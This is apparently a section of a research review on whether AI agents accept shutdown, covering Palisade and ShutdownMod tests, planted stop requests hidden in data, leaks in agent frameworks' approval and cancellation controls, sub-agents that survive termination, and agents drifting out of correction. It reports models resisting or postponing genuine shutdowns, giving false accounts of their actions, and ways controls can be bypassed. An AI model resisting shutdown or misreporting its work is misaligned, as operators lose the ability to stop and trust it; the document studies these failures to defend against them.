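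Krakovna and Kramar turn this count of goals into a probability by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits. Thorstad disputes this assumption with a counterexample. Suppose you come across someone's pet albino snake, unattended. You could steal it, kill it, use it to frighten children or walk away. You have never been in this situation, but you will almost certainly walk away, and adding more bad options hardly changes that. If all goals that fit your experience were equally likely, the chance of your walking away would be at most one half, and it would fall with every option added. Leading AI models also apply what they learn in one case to others. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, and one that has learned to honour stop requests will probably honour an unfamiliar one.

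Thorstad is right about this, and Krakovna and Kramar would hardly disagree, since they call the assumption a simplification and ask for work that relaxes it. It is less clear how much remains once it goes. Suppose training makes each goal that favours shutdown w times as likely as each of its n counterparts. The chance that the agent shuts down is then at most

w / (w + n).

With nine counterparts, this limit is 10% if all goals are equally likely, about 92% if w is 100, and 99% only when w reaches 891. So the theorem shows that training has to favour shutdown quite strongly in situations it never covered, but it does not show that trained agents will probably resist. People have to measure how strongly training favours shutdown in those situations.

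### The first tests

Palisade Research, which studies the behaviour of AI models, reported in July 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had interfered with its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. The models in the test were solving simple maths problems when they learned that their computer would shut down. Thorstad summarises the results of a fuller study, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade gave thirteen leading models a similar list of problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

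The models in these runs had instructions to solve the problems but none to accept shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when the researchers told it to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

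Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much about catastrophes from this. The models could do no significant harm by resisting. The evidence came from one study of one task. Once the models were instructed to comply, most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen. Finally, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, eliminated the resistance in three leading models by adding an explanation of how to comply. The resistance stayed at zero even when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

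The last finding is evidence against a strong drive to survive. Palisade's earlier experiments had produced some evidence for one. When Palisade warned models that they were running on the only computer with a copy of them and would never run again, all the models it tested resisted more often. But Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the story as fiction because it was so unrealistic. The models' explanations usually gave finishing the task as the reason for resisting.

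Even if that explanation is correct, it does not refute the theory, because Russell's machine also resists shutdown only to complete its task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result shows only that a clear enough instruction outweighed the task, but that is more encouraging. The accounts agent would presumably respond the same way if the firm told it that stopping takes priority over any payment and explained how to stop.

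The firm would still have to get those instructions right in advance. In Palisade's tests, codex-mini, another OpenAI model, prevented shutdown in 47% of runs although the instructions told it to allow shutdown even with its task unfinished. The models resisted more often when Palisade moved the instruction to accept shutdown from the user's message to the developer's, which OpenAI trains its models to prioritise. Palisade could not explain why. If researchers who study shutdown needed several attempts to find wording that worked, a small firm can't be sure that its first attempt will.

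Thorstad's point about the single model is also weaker than it looks, because a firm's agent may run on that model. If the bookkeeper's accounts agent does, it doesn't help her that the other twelve models don't resist. Unless she adds an instruction, the problem affects three of the thirteen models rather than one.

### Interrupting agents at work

In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (including Thornley) published much broader tests in *ShutdownMod*. They took records of agents at work, cut each one off partway through, inserted a shutdown request, and gave the result to a model as if it were in the middle of the job. This method can turn any record of an agent's work into a test, so the researchers did not have to invent a story around the shutdown.

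The records came from three sources. SWE-bench Verified contains bugs in real software for an agent to fix, Terminal-Bench 2 sets tasks that an agent does by typing commands, and SWE-chat consists of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The team used 50 tasks or conversations from each source, ten points of interruption and six different requests, which ranged from a plain order to stop to a notice that the agent had used 95% of its budget and must end at once. With seven models, this made 63,000 trials.

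The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first ask for verification that the request was genuine. Biyani and colleagues counted it as non-compliant if it postponed, refused or kept issuing commands for the task. Overall non-compliance rates were 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B, which anyone can download and run, had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below about 0.3% on all three.

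These rates are much lower than those Schlatter and colleagues found without an instruction to comply, which supports the sceptical case. At least two current models nearly always accept a stop in the middle of ordinary software work. GPT-5.6-Sol complied almost every time, though it should have done worse than its predecessor GPT-5 if resistance simply increased with capability. The two tests are too different to show that OpenAI solved the problem between the two models.

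Non-compliance was low on average, but it sometimes varied widely with the reason given for the request and the point at which it interrupted the task. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen was non-compliant in 27% of trials in which the request cited an emergency elsewhere in the company, but in only 2% of those in which the task had been cancelled. Its rate on the same benchmark fell from 22% near the start of a task to 3% near the end, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate on SWE-bench rose from under 2% to 6%. A developer who tested only one request at one point in a task could easily miss the conditions under which a model does not comply.

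A score of zero doesn't rule out non-compliance. Fable 5 had no non-compliant trials out of 3,000 on Terminal-Bench. If the trials were independent, its true rate of non-compliance would very probably be below 0.1%. But they came from only 50 tasks, each run 60 times. If all the trials on a task tended to go the same way, the evidence would be closer to 50 independent trials, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%.

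### Knowing who is asking

An agent should not obey every message that tells it to stop. The accounts agent reads invoices from strangers, and if a line in an invoice could halt it, any supplier could stop the firm's payroll. An agent that doubts a stop request may therefore be acting sensibly, and a test that gives it no way to resolve the doubt cannot distinguish caution from resistance.

Biyani and colleagues gave the models a way to check whether a shutdown request came from the trusted operator. Before the interruption, each model received the fingerprint of a public key, a short code that identifies the operator. A program outside the model used the matching private key to sign the shutdown request, the name of the task and the time. If the model asked for a check, the program verified the signature and returned the result. The signature works like those in Petrie's chip licenses, except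 that it authorizes a stop rather than continued operation. Because it covers the task as well as the message, nobody can reuse it to stop a different task.

The team also tested the models without any of this, so that the request arrived as plain text. According to the published rates, the check reduced Fable 5's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench from 23.0% to zero and Qwen's from 47.5% to 11.7%. But the two figures do not count the same things. Without the check, Biyani and colleagues counted every reply that did not register a stop, a postponement or a refusal as non-compliant. With the check, they put replies that contained neither a decision nor any work on the task in a separate category. Counting every failure to stop in both conditions gives a fairer comparison:

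| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Did not stop, without the check | Did not stop, with the check | Counted as non-compliant, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 26.1% | 11.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 28.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

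The check still helps six of the seven models, though Fable 5 fails to stop about one time in sixteen instead of never. DeepSeek fails about four times as often with the check as without it. The procedure with the check is more complicated, and a stop doesn't register if the model fills in the reply wrongly. Some of these extra failures may therefore be formatting errors, though for the bookkeeper they are still failed stops.

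To measure the opposite error, the team hid a request to stop in data that the agent read during its task, such as a file or the result of a database query. Here the right response was to carry on. Each model met 32 of these planted requests, without the signature check. All of them used the same wording, an emergency halt in the name of a human overseer, so it is useful to set them beside genuine requests with that wording:

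| Model, without the check | Genuine requests that failed, all six wordings | Genuine requests that failed, same wording as the planted ones | Planted requests that stopped the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 4% | 1 of 32 |
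| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 18% | 0 of 32 |

Biyani and colleagues conclude that when agents can't check the source of a request, those that ignore more planted requests also ignore more genuine ones. The first and last columns broadly support this. Gemini obeyed nearly everyone, and Qwen ignored the planted requests but also nearly half of the genuine ones.

The middle column suggests that the trade-off is less strict than that. When the wording was the same, Fable 5 obeyed 96% of the genuine requests and only one of the planted ones, while Kimi and DeepSeek obeyed all of the genuine ones and five of the planted ones. The location of the request presumably made the difference. So an agent can distinguish the two fairly well without a signature, at least when the request names a person in charge. The samples are small, though. One stop in 32 planted requests is compatible with a true rate of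 up to about 14%, and a supplier who wanted to halt the payroll could try again with more invoices.

How well the signature check prevents false stops is still unknown, because every request in the main trials carried a genuine signature and a model that obeyed without checking was not penalised. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped in almost all of its Terminal-Bench trials but obtained a verdict from the signature check in only 7% of them. That looks like perfect deference in these trials, but the same habit would lead it to obey forged requests too.

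A firm could avoid the problem by having the kernel check the signature, as ARYA Labs' kernel does with operator instructions. If the signature is valid, the kernel can block the agent's payments without input from the model. The model's ability to judge requests would then matter mainly for orderly stops, which require the model to act, for example by finishing a half-written record.

### Refusing a genuine request

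Some agents verified that the signature was genuine and still did not stop. These cases made up 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench, or about 0.8%, 0.2% and 0.4% of all trials, respectively. Though rare, they are the clearest failures in the study, because doubt about who sent the request cannot explain them. In one example, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it, saying it had completed the repair but not yet submitted it.

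Some of the non-compliant responses were apparently mistakes. In 18.5% of those on SWE-chat for which the team had a stated reason, the agent accepted the order in words but then chose the command for postponing. This was most common with the plainest request, "Stop now, please", to which Qwen failed to comply 18% of the time. Some of those failures may have come from picking the wrong command, so the 18% figure alone could lead an operator to overestimate how often Qwen resists direct orders. Simpler controls could prevent such mistakes.

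Another AI model sorted the remaining explanations into categories. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, which seldom used the check in such cases. In 26% to 34% of non-compliant responses, depending on the source, the agent put the task first or said that it had nearly finished. These responses come closest to what Russell's coffee example predicts, although saying that a task is nearly finished could also reflect ordinary conscientiousness.

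Kimi responded to the budget notice by hurrying, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." The notice told it to cease all activity, but it evidently took the mention of a budget as a deadline. Without the signature check, this request failed more often than any other. It failed 31% of the time on Terminal-Bench, compared with 3% for the halt request made in a human overseer's name. If the bookkeeper has to rely on a request, she should say who she is and that the agent must stop, and leave out any reason that the agent could treat as a problem to solve.

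Many agents gave no explanation. On SWE-bench, just over half of the non-compliant responses included none. In the runs without the check, 77% of the failures were silent, with the agent neither stopping nor registering a refusal. The GPT-4o agents in Munirathinam's experiment failed in much the same way. A firm that takes further action only when its agent refuses will therefore miss most of the failures, so it needs to check from outside whether the work has stopped.

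The explanations that models write are also poor evidence of their motives. Palisade Research found that models sometimes gave false accounts of what they had done. In one case, a model wrote that it had followed an instruction to interfere, when its instructions were the opposite. An agent that writes "the task comes first" may be describing why it carried on, or it may have carried on out of habit and then written a plausible reason.

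### Tests that look like tests

Biyani and colleagues blocked every command that the models issued, so a model that chose to stop did not shut anything down. Their trials therefore measure how an agent answers a shutdown request, which is only part of shutdown deference. An agent that had talked its operator out of sending a request would score as fully compliant. The trials barely test Thornley's second condition, that the agent not influence whether people press the button. Schlatter and colleagues came closer to testing it, because their models could interfere with the shutdown mechanism.

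In both studies, the agent's reason to carry on was a task someone had just given it. An agent that had acquired its own goal in training might behave differently, because the bookkeeper can rewrite an instruction but not a goal she doesn't know about. Biyani and colleagues suggest testing models that researchers have trained to have bad goals.

A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. To see how realistic their trials looked, the team had two other AI models estimate the probability that each record came from an evaluation. The average was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. SWE-chat conversations averaged 0.43 before the shutdown request and 0.79 after it, so the request itself made them look much more like tests. But the same two models gave 0.81 to a set of conversations from real use, which suggests that the SWE-chat trials look about as natural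 as real conversations. It is still unknown whether the models under test suspected an evaluation, because the estimates came from other models.

SWE-chat is thus the most informative of the three sources about everyday behaviour, and four of the seven models had no non-compliant responses on it. This result is good evidence that those models will usually accept a stop while writing software. It is much weaker evidence about the accounts agent, because none of the tasks involved payments, and it is barely relevant to the catastrophic circumstances Thorstad discusses.

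Those circumstances are especially hard to test. Researchers cannot give an agent a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, and a fictional one is likely to look artificial. Even within SWE-chat, the judges gave an average of 0.89 to conversations in which the request announced an emergency and 0.70 to those with a routine scheduled shutdown. The conversations differed in other ways too, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. But if dramatic requests do look more artificial, tests that more closely resemble the situation people worry about provide less evidence of what an agent would do if it believed the situation was real.

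## Does a stop command stop every action?

An agent can accept the bookkeeper's stop request and still go on paying suppliers if the software controls for approving, cancelling and timing out its requests are faulty. These controls usually come from a framework, a software library that developers use to build the program that carries out the model's requests.

Khan, an independent researcher, tested such controls in six widely used frameworks and published the results in a preprint in July 2026. The tests rest on four conditions, in which a gated action is one that the control is supposed to hold back:

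1. Approval: no gated action takes effect between a pause for approval and the decision.
2. Rejection: a rejected action never takes effect.
3. Resumption: no action takes effect twice when the agent resumes.
4. Cancellation and timeout: nothing more takes effect once the program has reported the stop.

None of the six frameworks met all of the conditions that applied to it.

### The e-mail that does not wait

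Suppose the accounts agent requests two actions in a single step: paying a supplier and e-mailing the supplier that the money is on its way. The firm requires the bookkeeper to approve payments. The framework starts both requests at once, so the e-mail goes out while the payment is held for her decision. If she rejects the payment, the supplier already has a message promising it.

Khan looked for this fault with small test programs that contained no model, so the results depended only on the framework. Each program made a log entry when an action would have become final. All five frameworks that request approval before acting let the second action through. The sixth, CrewAI, requests feedback only after the tool has run.

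| Framework | Another action ran during the approval pause | An earlier action ran again on resumption | An action landed after a reported cancellation | An action landed after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
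| CrewAI | No approval before acting | Not tested | Yes | No, but it reported the timeout only after the action had landed |

A framework's developers might reply that only the payment needed approval, so the e-mail could be sent. Khan grants that no vendor promises the four conditions in a formal specification. But LangGraph's documentation describes the control as a way to "pause graph execution", and a bookkeeper would take that to mean that the whole job pauses.

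She can't prevent the leak by deciding quickly, because the e-mail goes out in the same step that raises the pause, before the framework can accept any decision. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval ran during the pause, but none of the 331 scheduled for later steps or the 363 that depended on the approval did. A firm could therefore avoid the fault by giving each approval its own step. The agent would work more slowly, because actions that could have run side by side would have to wait, but that delay is probably acceptable for an agent that pays invoices.

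The firm could also require approval for the e-mail. That would presumably hold both actions, although LangGraph users have reported bugs when two approvals are pending at once.

The repeated actions have a different cause. After an approval, LangGraph runs the interrupted step again from the beginning. If the step pays a deposit and then asks the bookkeeper to approve the balance, it pays the deposit again after she approves. Three of the other frameworks avoid this by keeping a record of completed work.

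Whether a cancellation works can depend on how the tool is written. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread, which the framework cannot interrupt, finished its action after the framework had reported the cancellation. Tools written to be interruptible stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tried them. A developer who rewrites the payment tool could therefore stop cancellation from working without changing the cancel button's code.

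### How often models trigger the fault

The e-mail goes out early only if the model requests two actions in the same step. Khan ran four models through LangGraph on three tasks that tended to produce such requests. An action ran during the pause every time a model combined its requests, which happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. It happened in 133 of 300 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model.

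That perfect match largely results from how Khan set up the test. The models requested a consequential action together with a harmless lookup, and the test workflow put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on the other. If a firm attached the approval to the payment itself, the framework would hold the payment and let only the lookup through. The overall 18% rate is best read as how often these models combine requests on tasks chosen to encourage it.

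The fault hardly appeared on more natural tasks. Khan had GPT-4o and Claude handle customer-service cases from τ-bench, a benchmark written by other researchers. The models usually gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. In the 71 turns with a consequential action, they never combined that action with a lookup. GPT-4o asked for two or more changes at once in 9 of its 52 such turns, but Claude never did. Khan therefore calls the fault latent, meaning the framework contains it but the models' usual behavior seldom exposes it.

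Those habits depend on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs made up of two separate actions, such as publishing software and announcing it, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. "Pay this invoice and tell the supplier" is a job of the same kind. Such jobs are common in τ-bench, where the reference solutions for 60 of 165 tasks contain at least two changes. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may behave differently, but a firm that counts on its model to take one action at a time is relying on a habit that the next model may not share.

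Khan also found thirteen public bug reports of failures in these stop controls. Six were about repeated actions, two about cancellations, and five about approvals that ran in parallel. None described an action that went ahead while someone was deciding. Users may not notice when this happens, but so far the evidence for it comes from tests.

### A gate that remembers

Khan's repair is the external gate mentioned earlier, called SoundGate, which remembers which actions are waiting, rejected or done. A short piece of code around each tool, 22 lines in Python, submits the action to the gate and performs it only if the gate releases it. The gate makes these checks in order:

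1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released the same action in this run, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected the action, it refuses it again.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until someone decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action.

None of the 1,200 live runs leaked with the gate in place, and the gate blocked every fault Khan had found in the six frameworks. The frameworks still start actions too early or run them twice, but the gate now holds or refuses those actions.

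The gate does not pause the whole run while a payment awaits approval, so it holds the e-mail only if the firm has also marked e-mails as needing approval. If the bookkeeper rejects the payment, she still has to reject the e-mail separately or cancel the run. The gate also identifies duplicates only by their name and run. If the agent submits "pay invoice 1042" four times in one run, one payment goes out. If the agent uses a new name each time, the gate treats the four as different payments. Khan therefore recommends building the name from the invoice number or the details of the request, so that a repeated request always has the same name.

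The gate adds little delay. Khan ran 20 τ-bench cases in which every change passed through the gate and received immediate approval. The gate released all 20 changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, in cases that lasted over half a minute. If the gate saves each decision to disk so that it survives a crash, the delay rises to around ten milliseconds. Neither delay matters for a payment, especially one that waits minutes for a person to approve it.

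Khan verified that, in a model of the gate's logic, a rejected action is never released, no action is released twice, a cancelled run releases nothing more, and a gated action waits for approval. An exhaustive search of one version of the model, with four runs and three actions, covered about 75 million states without finding a violation, and a separate proof covers any number of runs and actions. The work also exposed two bugs that ordinary tests had missed, one of which could release the same action twice.

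All of this depends on complete mediation. If a developer forgets to wrap one tool, that tool bypasses the gate and nobody gets a warning. Khan tested two ways to close this gap by having the operating system block every network connection from the tools except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time someone uses it, and the second bank key in the spreadsheet is useless because the agent cannot reach the bank. Files and other local channels need separate restrictions. A program outside the barrier also has to send the payments that the gate releases, which makes that program part of the stop channel.

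### When nobody decides

The gate sets no limit on how long it holds an action, so if the bookkeeper is ill, the payment waits. The firm can add a watchdog, a small program that rejects any action still undecided after a set time. In Khan's test, the limit was half a second, and the rejection stood even when the agent resubmitted the action or a valid approval arrived late.

If the watchdog crashes, its rejection never arrives, but the action stays held because the gate releases an action only after approval. If the firm had instead set the gate to release actions unless the watchdog rejected them, the same crash would have released every one.

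A held payment can still lead to a double payment later. If the watchdog crashes on Friday with a payment waiting and the firm pays the supplier by hand, someone clearing the queue on Monday could approve the old payment as well. A hijacked watchdog would be worse than a crashed one, because in Khan's design the secret that signs rejections can also sign approvals.

### Helpers and leftover processes

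Cancelling a run at the gate stops only the actions that belong to that run. If the accounts agent has started a helper with its own run, the helper can keep making payments. To stop the helpers too, the firm has to either give them the same run number as the agent or cancel each helper's run.

A system can't stop sub-agents it doesn't know exist. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes sub-agents that continue unseen after someone terminates their supervisor agent. The report recommends recursive shutdown, in which a supervisor that is shutting down signals its sub-agents to do the same. This works if the supervisor can still send the signal. If someone kills the supervisor's process because the supervisor has stopped responding, the signal may never go out.

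A program outside the agents can stop them more reliably. In *L3M* (2026), a design for running agents that extend and improve themselves, retiring an agent removes its authority to run and also retires all its descendants, starting with the deepest. This order helps if the procedure is interrupted, because every agent still running has a parent above it and the program can find it again. Starting from the top could leave agents running without a parent. But a parent that is still running could replace the child agents it has just lost, so the program should first remove its ability to start new ones.

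Reid and colleagues also recommend giving agents a limited lifespan, so that orphans shut down on their own. Although nobody can renew a lifespan, a helper with a one-hour lifespan could start another helper in its last minute, and that one could do the same, indefinitely. Each helper should therefore expire no later than the agent that started it.

Their third control is a cap on the number of sub-agents and on how much they may do. Together with the lifespan, this limits the damage after a failed stop. If at most N helpers can run at once, each can make r payments an hour, and all of them expire within T hours, the number of further payments is at most

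N × r × T.

Five helpers that each make 12 payments an hour could make 30 more payments in the half hour they have left. Before it deploys the agent, the firm can decide whether that is acceptable.

The interface can also mislead a person trying to stop the work. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes an agent program in which a background process manages all the sessions, including those of sub-agents, and keeps them running after the user closes the window. This is convenient for long jobs, but if a bookkeeper closes the window to stop the agent's payments, the payments will continue.

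Even an explicit stop command may not reach the process doing the work. *Ring-0 by Default* reports experiments on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, showing that a task's identifier can refer to a wrapper around a process rather than the process itself. Stopping the task may then end only the wrapper, so the program reports a stop while the process continues. The experiments also found that sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions. A process that keeps running may therefore still have the permissions it needs to pay a supplier, so the firm should revoke the agent's access to the bank before looking for leftover processes.

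Lu combines these measures in a pattern called coordinated shutdown. While the agents work, a system they can't modify records every task they start, delegate or schedule. When someone orders a stop, a controller uses the records to cancel the tasks, disable the schedules and revoke access. A separate verifier then checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining permissions instead of accepting the controller's report. If the records are incomplete, the controller may have to stop unrelated work as well. Lu doesn't test the pattern, but the independent check directly addresses the false reports in *Ring-0 by Default*.

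Lu's controller also has to disable saved instructions that could restart the work, and people should review any saved material before they let the agent resume. All three coding agents in *Ring-0 by Default* accepted a forged entry in a saved session as a message from the user. If the accounts agent's records contain a false instruction to pay someone, stopping the agent does not remove the instruction, and the agent may carry it out in its next session.

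### Actions already taken and tasks half done

A gate can't recall an action it has released. If the bank has received the payment request but not yet replied, Khan's gate can't stop the payment or determine whether it succeeded. *L3M* can rewind an agent to an earlier point and restore files the agent changed, but it can't undo a web request the agent has sent. The firm can sometimes reverse an action by taking another, such as asking the supplier for a refund, but the supplier has to agree.

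Stopping a task partway can also leave things worse than finishing it or never starting it. Card payments often have two stages, an authorization that reserves the money and a capture that takes it. If the bookkeeper stops the agent between the two, the money stays reserved. Khan's gate treats the two stages as separate actions and can hold either, but it does not undo the first when someone rejects the second. Khan suggests that firms require approval at the stage they can't reverse.

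Suppose the bookkeeper cancels the payroll after 20 of 40 employees have been paid. The cancelled run cannot resume, so the firm has to start a new one to pay the rest. But the gate checks for duplicates only within a run, so it would let the new run pay the first 20 again. To prevent this, the firm needs a record that lasts from one run to the next. Some payment services keep such a record. Each payment carries a unique token, and the service rejects any token it has already received.

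Other tasks are dangerous to interrupt. An agent may have taken a service offline for repairs, or may be the only thing running it. Lu says that if a service has to continue, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops. That is sensible for a planned shutdown, but in an emergency it keeps a misbehaving agent running while people prepare the replacement. The firm therefore needs to have the replacement ready before the agent starts work.

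The process plants Perez describes fail into a defined safe state, and Khan applies the same idea to agents by holding back each outside action when a stop arrives. For most office work, refusing all further actions is a good safe state. For a task that is dangerous when half done, designers have to choose a different safe state. They could group the steps so that either all of them take effect or none does, or write a fixed routine that brings the task to a safe point. A program outside the agent should run that routine, with permission for those steps only. If the agent ran it, the firm would be trusting an agent it had just decided to stop.

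### What "stopped" can mean

A message that an agent has stopped can mean that the model agreed to stop, that its process ended, or that the gate is refusing its actions. One of these can be true without the others. A tool that survives a cancellation may keep computing for an hour, but if every action has to pass the gate and the gate is refusing them, none of its work reaches the bank. An agent whose process ended immediately may already have scheduled a payment for tomorrow.

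For the bookkeeper, the most useful meaning of "stopped" is that nothing more will take effect. Someone can establish this for every route through the gate, as long as the cancellation also covers the helpers. On any other route, it depends on how well the firm has found and ended the leftover work. She can't expect "stopped" to mean that the firm is back where it was before the agent started.

A good stop command would therefore report when the gate began refusing everything, which actions it had released before then, which helpers or processes the verifier could not account for, and which tasks were left half done. It would list separately any payments whose outcome is still unknown. The bookkeeper should check those against the bank's statement before anyone sends them again.

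## Can a write-lock hold against an agent more capable than its designers?

The leaks Khan found were accidents, since nothing in the tests was looking for a way around the controls. An agent with a reason to keep running might look for one, and if it were more capable than the controls' designers, it might find routes they never considered. This possibility deserves attention now because AI agents under test in 2026 acted outside the boundaries their developers intended. The dispute over structural locks is about whether any lock people can build would survive such a search.

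### What better reasoning does not change

One argument for locks is that they work whatever the agent's goals are. *Parallax* (2026) compares relying on prompts and training to asking computer users to follow a security policy that the operating system does not enforce, which prevents careless violations but does not stop someone determined to break the rules. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* therefore aims to preserve human authority even over a system "more capable than the people supervising it".

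Some barriers do not require people to outthink the agent. ARYA Labs' kernel accepts an operator's instruction only with a valid digital signature. With the best published methods, a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need trillions of years to forge one. If the agent found a method a thousand times faster, it would still need billions of years. But nobody has proved that a quick method is impossible, and a large quantum computer could run one, so this barrier depends on a conjecture that a better mathematician might refute. A missing connection is a stronger barrier, because reasoning alone cannot send a payment if no cable or radio link joins the agent's machine to the bank. The agent might still persuade someone to install a link.

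A lock that can be broken still buys time and evidence. Suppose each attempt to break it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, and each failed attempt has a one-in-ten chance of alerting someone who then cuts the agent's power. The agent's chance of getting through before anyone notices is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1) ≈ 1%.

Without the alerts, an agent that kept trying would almost certainly succeed eventually. However, a very capable agent might plan quietly and make a single attempt with a good chance of success, and there would be no earlier failures to notice.

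### What designers leave out

A proof about a lock covers a mathematical model of it, and a real machine does many things that the model omits. For example, the time a program takes to reject a wrong key can reveal how much of the key was right. Dobrin and Chmiel closed this leak in their kernel by making the comparison take the same time wherever the error is. The pattern of approvals and refusals may also give information away, and they list that leak as still open. Engineers can close the leaks they know about, but an agent that understands the machine better than they do may find others.

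The accounts agent also has to affect the world to be useful. Engineers could seal it in a machine with no connections, but then it could not pay anybody. Once it can write to the bookkeeper, it can influence her, and she can do things it cannot, such as signing an instruction or plugging in a cable. The kernel checks actions and leaves the content of messages to other software, so a persuasive message passes through the lock like any other. Restricting the agent to a few fixed phrases would reduce its influence, but it would also make the agent less useful.

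A lock also protects only what its designers thought to lock. Two papers from 2026 argue that designers tend to protect the parts of an agent they can see, while the less visible parts that determine its behaviour still change.

### Layers beneath the instructions

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, describes agents that keep running and remembering between tasks. Such an agent has five layers that can change:

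1. its original training;
2. later training in how to behave;
3. a written description of its role;
4. its memory;
5. any changes it makes to its own weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned.

People can easily read the role description and restore an earlier version. They can read the memory too, but not tell how strongly each entry will affect the next decision. Changes to the weights are almost impossible to interpret except by watching what the agent does. Tallam gives each layer a score for how hard it is to govern:

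g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05),

where μ is how often the layer changes, c how strongly it affects behaviour further along, r how easily people can reverse a change and o how easily they can observe it, all between 0 and 1. In Tallam's illustration the role description scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and weights 0.90. Tallam chose the inputs to explain the idea and did not measure them, so the ranking is part of the argument and not evidence for it.

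Because the layers affect one another, undoing a change late may not undo its effects. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem. Suppose someone changes the accounts agent's role description from "careful" to "decisive", and the bookkeeper restores it a month later. By then the agent has filled its memory with notes about how much people like quick answers, and those notes still affect its work after the description is restored.

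Tallam tested this on a small OpenAI model with five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. A second model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The average score was 2.0 with the original description, 7.0 with the edited description and the memories collected under it, and 5.4 after Tallam restored the description but kept the memories. So 68% of the change survived, or (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0). But the memories came from conversations in which users rewarded speed and confidence, so the agent may have been following those recorded preferences, which could have affected it even without the edit.

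A second experiment used two models from different companies and measured how far their answers moved from the originals. After the restoration, the answers were still nearly 80% as far from the originals in meaning as they had been before it. Tallam acknowledges that this may reflect a general sensitivity to any change in the prompt rather than a lasting effect of the edit. The design makes a lasting effect unlikely, because the "memory" was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers written in advance, so nothing in the restored agent's input depended on the earlier edit.

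Neither experiment changed a model's weights or asked an agent to stop, so for shutdown the paper offers an argument with a little suggestive evidence about memory. It is a good argument against relying on a locked instruction file, but it does not affect a gate outside the agent, which blocks a payment whichever layer produced the request. The argument still matters before and after a stop. If the bookkeeper checks only the role description, she may see no reason to stop an agent whose behaviour has drifted, and if she restores only the description before restarting it, the drift may come back. Tallam recommends reviewing an agent as often as its deepest changeable layer changes. The firm could make that easier by keeping the weights fixed and restoring the memory along with the description.

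### An agent that no longer learns from correction

An agent can leave its stop button alone and still become impossible to correct. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) call this structural incorrigibility in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. It can happen to an agent that can alter how it learns, even if the agent has no wish to resist. The agent makes changes that improve its work, and some of them happen to weaken the effect of future corrections.

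In the simplest example, an agent learns from rewards for completed tasks and from people's corrections, and it gradually adjusts its learning rule to give the corrections less weight. If each adjustment cut that weight by a fifth, a correction would have about 11% of its original effect after ten adjustments. The accounts agent would still accept the bookkeeper's corrections and might get better at its job, but the corrections would barely change what it did next. An agent could also lose the concepts it needs to understand a correction, or begin to reject any change that would make it easier to teach.

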